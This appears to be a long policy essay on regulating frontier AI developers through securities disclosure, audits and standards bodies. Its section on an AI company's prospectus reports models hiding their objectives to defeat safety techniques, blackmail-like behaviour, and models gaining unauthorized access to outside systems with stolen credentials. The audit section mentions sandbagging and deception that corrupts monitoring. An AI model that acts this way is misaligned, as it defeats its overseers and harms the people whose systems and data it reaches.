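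The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its likely effect on the company. It may leave out technical details that would hamper the response, and the US Attorney General can postpone publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A companion rule requires companies to describe in each annual report how they manage cyber risk and who oversees that work.

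Strauss and colleagues argue that the rule has worked and that companies now report attacks faster and in a more comparable form. They say companies adapted easily because SEC staff had been issuing guidance on the subject since 2011, so they want guidance on AI to come before a rule.

The AI version would apply when a failure had a meaningful effect on a company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results, but not merely because a model had changed. This open-ended test has an advantage over the list in SB 53. If OpenAI had been a public company in July 2026, its lawyers would have had to consider whether the Hugging Face break-in was material, and the prospect of lawsuits and new regulation might well have made it so. Under SB 53, they needed to consider nothing further once they saw that the break-in fell outside the four categories.

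A cyberattack is usually easier to recognise as an event than a gradual AI failure, because it has an intruder and a date that is eventually established. A lending model that slowly drifts into mispricing loans has neither, so a company that doesn't want to report the problem can put off reporting for some time by deciding that nothing reportable has happened yet.

### What 7,856 filings contained

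To show that companies under-report AI risks, Strauss and colleagues collected every AI-related 8-K they could find from 1 November 2022 to 18 September 2025. After removing duplicates, they had 7,856 filings from 1,741 companies. They used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to label the tone of each filing that contained enough readable text.

| Tone | Filings | Share of those labelled |
|---|---|---|
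| Positive | 4,952 | 67% |
| Negative | 1,367 | 18% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15% |

Positive filings outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one. Most announced financial results or commercial agreements, such as licences and cloud contracts, and few dealt with safety. Companies mostly reported AI's effects on their business under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all. Strauss and colleagues take this as a sign that companies don't know where to report them.

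The count is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. Companies must announce major agreements on Form 8-K, and they sign agreements that they expect to help them, so one would expect most of these filings to be positive even if companies hid nothing. The brief does not compare them with 8-Ks on other subjects or report any human check of the model's labels. A better test would start with known AI failures at public companies and count how many led to a filing.

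In the study, Amazon made 14 AI-related submissions in nearly three years, Meta 12, Nvidia 11 and Microsoft 10. Materiality depends on the size of the company, so a contract or failure that would transform a small software firm may be trivial to Amazon. Strauss and colleagues conclude that an incident rule alone would miss much of what the largest companies do, so they also want the annual section.

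Supporters of applying securities disclosure rules to AI companies find better evidence in the annual reports that companies already file. They cite a count by the software company Arize AI, which found that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 reports. They also cite an academic study that found that much of this language is boilerplate. SEC staff have also written to companies to ask for specifics.

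### Companies that stay private

None of this would have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic when the brief came out in October 2025. Both were private, so they did not have to file regular reports, although fraud law still applied to them.

A company can have that duty without selling shares to the public. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a company to register with the SEC once it has more than a certain number of shareholders. The limit used to be 500, which pushed Google and Facebook toward going public. In 2012 the JOBS Act raised it to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited", meaning wealthy or professional investors. Employees who receive shares as pay no longer count. A special purpose vehicle, a company set up to pool investors' money, counts as one shareholder. If 3,000 people invest in an AI developer through 30 such vehicles, the developer has 30 shareholders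 under this rule and does not have to register.

Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind each investment vehicle, which would put that developer over the limit. They would also narrow the exemption for employees, and they suggest requiring a company to report once it has raised $1 billion privately over its lifetime or has 250 shareholders.

Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, would change the test for registration so that a company's valuation, revenue or reach could trigger it, however few people owned the company. Few people think the public needs the accounts of Cargill or Mars, which are private and enormous. Moini argues that frontier developers differ because so many other businesses now run on their models that a failure at one developer spreads at once. An OpenAI outage in June 2025 lasted about twelve hours and disabled customer-service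 tools that companies had built on its models. A developer could register without listing on an exchange, remaining privately owned while publishing audited accounts, major contracts and the names of its directors.

This is a good argument for financial transparency, but it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, because a small developer with few customers could build a hazardous one and stay below any threshold based on size. Moini accepts this limit and calls securities law the wrong tool for regulating AI safety.

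The exemptions have mattered a great deal in practice. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round that valued it at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That round was 65 times the lifetime cap suggested in the brief. The company published a prospectus five months later because it had decided to go public. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027.

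### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November. That evening the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) described the company as the first major AI lab to go public.

At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the $81.3 billion offering sold roughly 5.4% of it. The underwriters then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, or about 6.2%, not counting a private placement that closed at the same time.

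The buyers got very little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives a company formed by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects the majority of the board. New shareholders who dislike the company's approach to safety can sell their shares, but they don't have enough votes to change it.

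Their influence therefore has to come through the share price, but the offering gives this theory little support. Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, as Ortutay reported. After investors had had more than three weeks to read a prospectus that listed human extinction among its risks, the company sold more shares at a higher price. Investors may have allowed for the danger long before, since chief executive Dario Amodei had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Either way, there is no sign that disclosing the danger made capital more expensive.

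### What the prospectus said about safety

Risk factors fill 93 of the document's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, had 38 pages of risk factors.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It told investors that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that people had already got around its safeguards, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also doubted that the entire insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophe.

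Anthropic was surprisingly frank about how its models behave. Nolan reports that the company admitted its models had become better at defeating some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Since the models write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its safety research, a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to detect it. According to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company also said that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail.

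The incident disclosures were more specific. During cybersecurity tests, four models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, gathered more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. It had published an account of these incidents in September, before the prospectus.

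In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs to reduce it. He complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The key sentence does attribute the worry to unnamed people inside and outside the company. American accounting rules don't require a company to separate safety research from its other research and development, so investors have no right to a precise figure for safety spending.

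Anthropic's safety documents are organised around evidence and argument. Its August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages and analyses three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, tries to reconstruct the formal reasoning behind the misalignment analysis. The table of contents of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had separate headings for experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and the results of tests before release, and it stated the conclusion that the models had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals. A reader can dispute that conclusion, or the measured results in the Claude Opus 4 system card, much more easily than a warning that something "could" go wrong.

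The prospectus is stronger on money, and its figure for revenue from rule-breaking customers is the best evidence in this episode for using securities law. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its usage rules. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If the same share held in that quarter, these customers paid Anthropic between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion. Some experts think many of them were querying Anthropic's models in bulk to copy them. None of the state AI laws requires companies to disclose this share of revenue, yet it suggests both how much misuse gets through and how much income the company would lose by stopping it.

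Mills also pointed to Anthropic's acknowledgment that its success depends on building the most capable models, and that their capabilities could advance faster than its safety measures. Anthropic wrote this for investors, but a regulator could learn a good deal from it.

### Shareholders' losses and everyone else's

The main objection is that a danger to the public matters under securities law only so far as it matters to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents all appear in the prospectus as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam, and found one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of workers losing their skills. The comparison is a little unfair, since some of the register's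 cases involve other organisations' systems, such as a fraud-detection algorithm in the Netherlands, but he is right that the prospectus presents public dangers as risks to the company.

Those losses can differ from the public's in two ways. First, a harm can be terrible for its victims but small for the company. Damage of $1 billion is enough for a catastrophe under the state laws, but it is less than 0.07% of Anthropic's value at the offering, and shareholders bear that loss only if the company has to pay. Second, shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If there is a 1% chance of an accident that bankrupts Anthropic, shareholders' expected loss is $15 billion whether the accident does $1.5 trillion or $15 trillion of damage, but the victims' expected loss is ten times larger in the second case.

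Investors seem to reason this way. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences. This is sensible for an investor, because no portfolio would do well if humanity ended.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, concede that no disclosure system will fix every AI risk. But they argue that most of the harm AI does will come from ordinary commercial decisions, and that lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation eventually make such harm expensive for the company. Publishing the facts early also gives legislators information to act on. They even say that stories of runaway superintelligence don't belong in corporate filings.

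A year later Anthropic put that story into its filing. Its lawyers may only have been guarding against future lawsuits, but the disclosure fits the Supreme Court's method in *Basic*, which weighs an event's probability against its magnitude. An improbable disaster can be material if it would destroy the company. Securities law can therefore cover catastrophic risk, and its defenders understated its scope in this respect. But it still doesn't require a company to estimate the harm such a disaster would do to others.

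As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served them. But Chakravorti finds that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement", in which the company would have to state, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. The SEC would probably need new powers from Congress to require one from every developer, since its disclosure rules exist chiefly to protect investors.

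## The case for audits of AI developers modelled on financial audits

A company would write its own Public Risk Statement, as it already writes its own prospectus and system cards. Some researchers see this as the weakness of any disclosure scheme and think the audit is the part of securities regulation most worth copying. An investor in Anthropic never sees the company's bank statements or most of its contracts, and relies instead on an accounting firm that has seen them and signed a short opinion.

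A similar arrangement might suit AI safety, because developers have good reasons to keep much of the evidence secret. A detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Few readers could judge the test results even if a developer published them all. An auditor with the right expertise could read the secret material and publish a conclusion.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. His 47 co-authors come from universities, think tanks and testing organizations, and they don't all endorse every claim. Some work for organizations that could expect more business if audits became compulsory, such as Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions.

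### What an AI auditor would examine

Under the plan, an auditor verifies what a developer claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The evaluation is needed because a developer could easily pass the verification by claiming almost nothing, for example only that it thought about safety before a release.

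The plan applies to developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. State laws use computing power instead, which is easier to measure but less closely tied to what a model can do. Eight principles describe how the audits should work:

- They cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
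- They examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.
- They tell readers how much confidence to place in the result.
- Auditors get deep access to confidential material, under arrangements that protect it.
- Conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change.
- Auditors are independent and expert.
- They follow a standard process but choose their own tests.
- They publish their scope, confidence and conclusions in a standard form.

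Examining the whole company is the biggest departure from current practice, in which outsiders mostly test one model at a time. A favorable result for one model can be accurate but misleading, because the developer may run a riskier version internally, connect the tested model to new tools a week later, or protect its public service well while leaving the weights easy to steal. An audit of only released products would have missed the research model that most of the Hugging Face agents were running on.

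Some evidence suggests that outside checks improve safety. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American governments' AI institutes found problems that developers fixed before release. But those tests covered particular models, and nobody has yet audited a whole developer in the way the plan describes.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much they can rule out, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They stress that the cost estimates are rough.

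| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; training and test logs; incident history; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
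| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer states that its new model can't reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack. At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks trying to get such help from the model and reports finding no evidence that the model can provide it. The auditor takes the developer's word for most other things.

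At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and reads the release records to see whether managers followed their own procedure. It uses a statistical signature to confirm that customers are getting the model it tested. It also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

An AAL-3 auditor also tracks how the developer uses its computing power, to check that it hasn't secretly trained a more dangerous model. An AAL-4 auditor plans for the possibility that the developer is lying and has the money and skill to do it well. Brundage and colleagues think the US and China might one day need this level of audit to verify an agreement between them.

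They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. A leader could be defined as a company that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models). In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

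The recommended levels provide less than the reasonable assurance of a financial audit, which covers fraud as well as error. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would often miss deliberate deception by a developer, so AAL-3 is the nearest equivalent to what shareholders already get. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some other professions' standards. Calling it an audit is risky because the public may assume that somebody has checked for fraud.

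### What the plan takes from accounting

Accountants have long shown that outsiders can read a company's secrets without leaking them. Brundage and colleagues also adopt the profession's distinction between what management says and direct evidence. The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, in 2020 showed why that distinction matters. For several years its auditor had relied on a trustee's documents as proof of money supposedly held in Asian bank accounts, without confirming it with the bank. About €1.9 billion of that money probably never existed.

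They also borrow the rule on missing evidence. If a company refuses to let a financial auditor see something important, the auditor qualifies its opinion or declines to give one. An AI auditor would likewise draw an unfavorable conclusion from an unjustified refusal. The consequences would be much weaker, because a company that obstructs its financial auditor can't go public, while an AI developer that did the same could still release its model unless a law or an important customer requires a good result.

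The plan departs from financial auditing in areas where that profession has performed badly. Brundage and colleagues want to move away from letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. They also warn against checklists that miss the main danger, and against a single annual verdict on systems that may change within days. They propose that private auditors do the work under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology.

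The largest gap is in the standards. Financial auditors compare a company's books with a detailed set of accounting rules, but nobody has yet agreed on similarly detailed criteria for AI safety. Until such criteria exist, auditors will mostly have to judge developers against the law and the developers' own promises.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois has made that kind of audit compulsory. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. According to LegiScan, the statute also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

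The audit and safety-framework duties both begin on 1 January 2028, so auditors won't have a full year of compliance with the Illinois framework rules to examine until the end of 2028.

DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, but the auditor examines the company's compliance. The auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, applied the safeguards it described and reported incidents on time. These are mostly questions about internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff do what they should. An auditor could confirm that every release went through the required review without knowing whether the review was any good. A clean result wouldn't certify that a model is safe, and a developer with an undemanding framework would get one more easily.

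Even so, an audit of this kind would probably have caught that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra left out risk tiers, because the auditor would have compared the card with the company's governance framework. One weakness is that an annual audit can come months after a release, whereas a company going public needs its auditor's report before it sells any shares.

The penalties are also small. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about $1 million, so a company that skipped its audit might lose no more on a first violation than it saved. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million roughly every 24 minutes. If customers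 and insurers learn of a bad audit, they may care more about it than the company does about the fine.

California's *SB 813* and *AB 1405*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, define audits similarly. Under these laws, a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws deal with who may carry out such audits, but do not require frontier developers to have one.

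### The White House commitment

The federal government has asked for something broader but left it voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted the leading American AI companies and published what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Its four layers are internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

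Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the commitment as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells AI assessments.

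The companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The commitment closely resembles the system of checks that the SEC enforces at public companies.

Much of that system comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The table compares the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) with the nearest rules for public companies.

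| Layer | What the AI companies agreed to | Nearest rule for public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Management assesses its controls over financial reporting every year |
| Internal monitoring | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 | The NYSE requires an internal audit function; Sarbanes-Oxley does not |
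| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor examines the accounts and, at larger companies, the controls too |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor |

A financial control might require two people to approve any payment above a certain size. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley makes management report each year on whether such controls work, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives its own opinion. An equivalent control at an AI developer might block a model's release until the safety team signed off on the test results. The auditor would pick several releases and look for the signature and its date.

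Section 301 gives the board's audit committee authority over the auditor, so that managers can't easily dismiss an accountant who asks awkward questions. Under the December deadlines, the AI companies' board committees will review compliance, which is useful but doesn't by itself protect an auditor from the managers being audited. Section 301 also requires the committee to set up a way for employees to complain anonymously about the accounts. AI developers could copy this quite cheaply, and their engineers may know of problems, such as skipped tests, that an auditor doesn't.

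The biggest difference is what happens to people who break the rules. Under section 302, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify its reports, and section 906 makes it a crime to certify a report they know to be false. The Joint Commitment is only "morally binding", a phrase quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and keep the promise without ever receiving a report.

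The commitment has some legal force. Every signatory except OpenAI is a listed company or belongs to one, so lying to investors about its safety audit could be securities fraud. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the commission's chairman helps lead the task force. Laws against deceiving investors and consumers would punish a false claim about an audit, but they wouldn't stop a company from openly abandoning the commitment.

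### Internal audit at AI developers

Large public companies usually have internal auditors, employees who test the company's controls and report to the board's audit committee rather than to the managers they check. The accounting firm EY, in a guide for audit committees, lists setting up and supporting an internal audit function as one of the committee's duties.

An internal auditor at an AI developer could follow a model from training to release, which an auditor who visits once a year can't do. If a team dropped a test to meet a launch date, the internal auditor could notice and raise the matter the same day. Whether the monitoring teams promised for 31 December can work this way depends on whom they report to, because a team that reports to the head of the product it monitors is part of management.

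Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders on its own, and they cite Boeing to show the danger of letting a company certify itself. Boeing employees had authority to check aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and Boeing came to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes had several causes, but the surveys suggest why an employee who sees a problem may keep quiet.

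### California's Assure Act

The Assure Act, which some California legislators introduced in December 2026, would give outside auditors similarly close access by placing third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies. It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

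An auditor who works inside an AI company resembles a bank examiner more than an accountant. American regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks, where they can investigate problems as they develop. A similar arrangement at an AI developer would be closer to AAL-3 than to the annual audit in Illinois, especially if the auditors could examine whatever they liked. But permanent auditors may grow too friendly with the people they check, a risk familiar to bank regulators.

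The bill would also let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Financial auditors have no comparable power, even over a company they expect to fail.

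## The case for an industry standards body modelled on financial regulators

Financial auditors depend on institutions that AI auditors don't yet have. When an accounting firm audits Anthropic, it checks the company's books against rules from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) may later read the firm's working papers to check the audit. Brokers who sell the shares must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) or risk losing the right to trade. Some reformers think prospectuses and audits are only as reliable as the bodies that set and enforce their rules, and that readers won't be able to compare or trust AI safety reports until AI has similar ones.

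### FASB, the PCAOB and FINRA

All three are legally private nonprofits, and the SEC supervises them to different degrees.

| | FASB | PCAOB | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Writes accounting standards | Registers and inspects firms that audit public companies; writes auditing standards | Writes and enforces rules for brokers |
| Founded | 1973 | 2002 | 2007, from a body that dates to 1939 |
| Who picks the board | Trustees of a private foundation | The SEC | Member firms elect some governors; the board appoints others |
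| Main funding | Fees on public companies | Fees on public companies and brokers | Fees on member firms |
| SEC's power | Can override its standards | Approves its rules and budget; can remove board members | Approves its rules; hears appeals |

Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription for $3 million and books all the revenue in the first year. Under FASB's standard, the company would normally have to spread it over all three. If the auditor missed this, a PCAOB inspector might catch the mistake and criticize the audit. If a broker lied to customers about the company's sales, FINRA could fine him or bar him from the industry. Suppose instead that an AI developer reports that its new model poses a "low" risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. No common rule defines "low", no inspector reviews the evaluator's work, and no industry body can discipline the developer.

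FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes go through public comment first and often take a few months. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

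### How long accounting standards took

Before the 1929 crash, American companies largely chose their own accounting methods, and some told their shareholders very little. In the early 1930s, the New York Stock Exchange and the accountants' professional institute agreed on a few broad principles. Congress then gave the SEC the power to write accounting rules, but in 1938 the agency decided to accept methods with "substantial authoritative support" and left the accounting profession to provide that support.

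A part-time committee of accountants issued 51 bulletins between 1939 and 1959. Its successor, the Accounting Principles Board, was also part-time, and most of its members came from firms that depended on clients. In 1962 the board ruled on how companies should record a new tax credit. Several of the largest accounting firms refused to follow the ruling, the SEC allowed both the board's method and the alternative, and in 1964 the board did the same. FASB replaced the board in 1973, 44 years after the crash. Its members worked full-time and had to leave their previous jobs. Congress created the PCAOB 29 years later, in response to the Enron fraud.

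Auditors also learned from failures. In 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have reported millions of dollars of stock in warehouses that didn't exist, and its auditors had never gone to look. The next year, the profession told its members to attend stock counts and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them.

A full-time, well-funded AI body could probably move faster than those committees did. But auditors sometimes learned which check they were missing only after a fraud, and more funding doesn't make that kind of lesson come sooner.

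### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would resemble FINRA, with federal oversight and a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

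It would work as follows:

- The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as a frontier model.
- Developers would share these models with it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
- Working with federal agencies and the national laboratories, it would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
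- Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.

The rules would cover only frontier models, including foreign and open ones. Because the threshold depends on test scores, the rules would apply to a small company that trained a very capable model cheaply, which the state laws' computing threshold might miss. The body would at first develop its tests with the companies, then write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

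The last of the four steps, a safety test that every model must pass, goes well beyond what FINRA does. FINRA can bar a dishonest broker from the industry, but it doesn't judge whether a company's shares are good enough to sell. That kind of judgment is called merit regulation, and the safety test would apply it to models. Hassabis's proposal combines FINRA's funding and federal supervision with a power more like a drug regulator's. He is much less specific about disclosure, which appears mainly as a "best practice" of publishing model cards. He also doesn't specify how many board seats the companies would hold or when the government could overrule the body.

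Other technology executives supported the idea, including Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Under the Joint Commitment that the companies signed in September, each hires its own auditor instead of answering to a shared body.

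The Trump administration was considering a similar plan that July. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, describes a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Under the proposal, Wall Street firms and AI companies would set safety standards together. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but the president had not yet seen it. AI companies had complained that federal intervention was unpredictable. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable its two best models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a new model at the government's request.

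The report left open what the tests would be, who would pay for them and what the SEC would do. One drawback of putting the SEC in charge is that its staff would find it hard to overrule the body they were supervising. They can recognise a misleading balance sheet, but they have no experience of judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### A more detailed design

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, had already published a fuller plan on the legal site Lawfare in April. He argues mainly that competition discourages careful testing, because a developer that spends an extra month on it releases its model later and may lose customers to a rival that didn't. Thomas points out that Anthropic dropped a safety commitment because its competitors hadn't made the same one, and that OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. If the law made every leading developer join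 one body and follow its rules, none would lose business by being careful. The law would also protect the companies from antitrust suits over the standards they agreed on.

Under his plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require developers above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join an SRO. The agency would designate the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association that included every major developer except xAI that April, as the SRO. Each member company would get a board seat, and independent directors approved by the agency would hold the rest. Members' fees would cover the budget, so the body could pay market salaries and wouldn't depend on Congress for money each year. Developers would lend it safety researchers to help write the audit rules.

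The agency has the final say over rules and penalties. A small rule change, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect at once and the agency could suspend it afterwards, as happens with FINRA. The statute would give the agency months, not years, to decide on larger changes.

In Thomas's example, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are bad, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) can suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency can sue if the SRO does nothing.

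He also posted the article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, as *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, and acknowledged that many details of governance were still unspecified. One of them is the balance between industry and independent directors on the board. FINRA must have a majority of independent directors. If a dozen developers each had a seat, an AI body would need at least thirteen independent directors for a majority, and most of the experts in the field work for the companies.

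### What California and Virginia have enacted

No state has created a FINRA for AI. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are closer to the PCAOB's job of registering auditors.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a title for auditors who have shown that they know how to assess an AI system's risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider applicants' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also work out procedures for suspending an IVO that lies in its reports or fails to protect its computers.

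*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer has one reason to take part, because a court hearing a claim that its model caused harm may treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a tougher one for safety. The commission would have been the closest thing in American law to a FASB for AI. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and the final law has no commission. Instead, the agency must convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers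 from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

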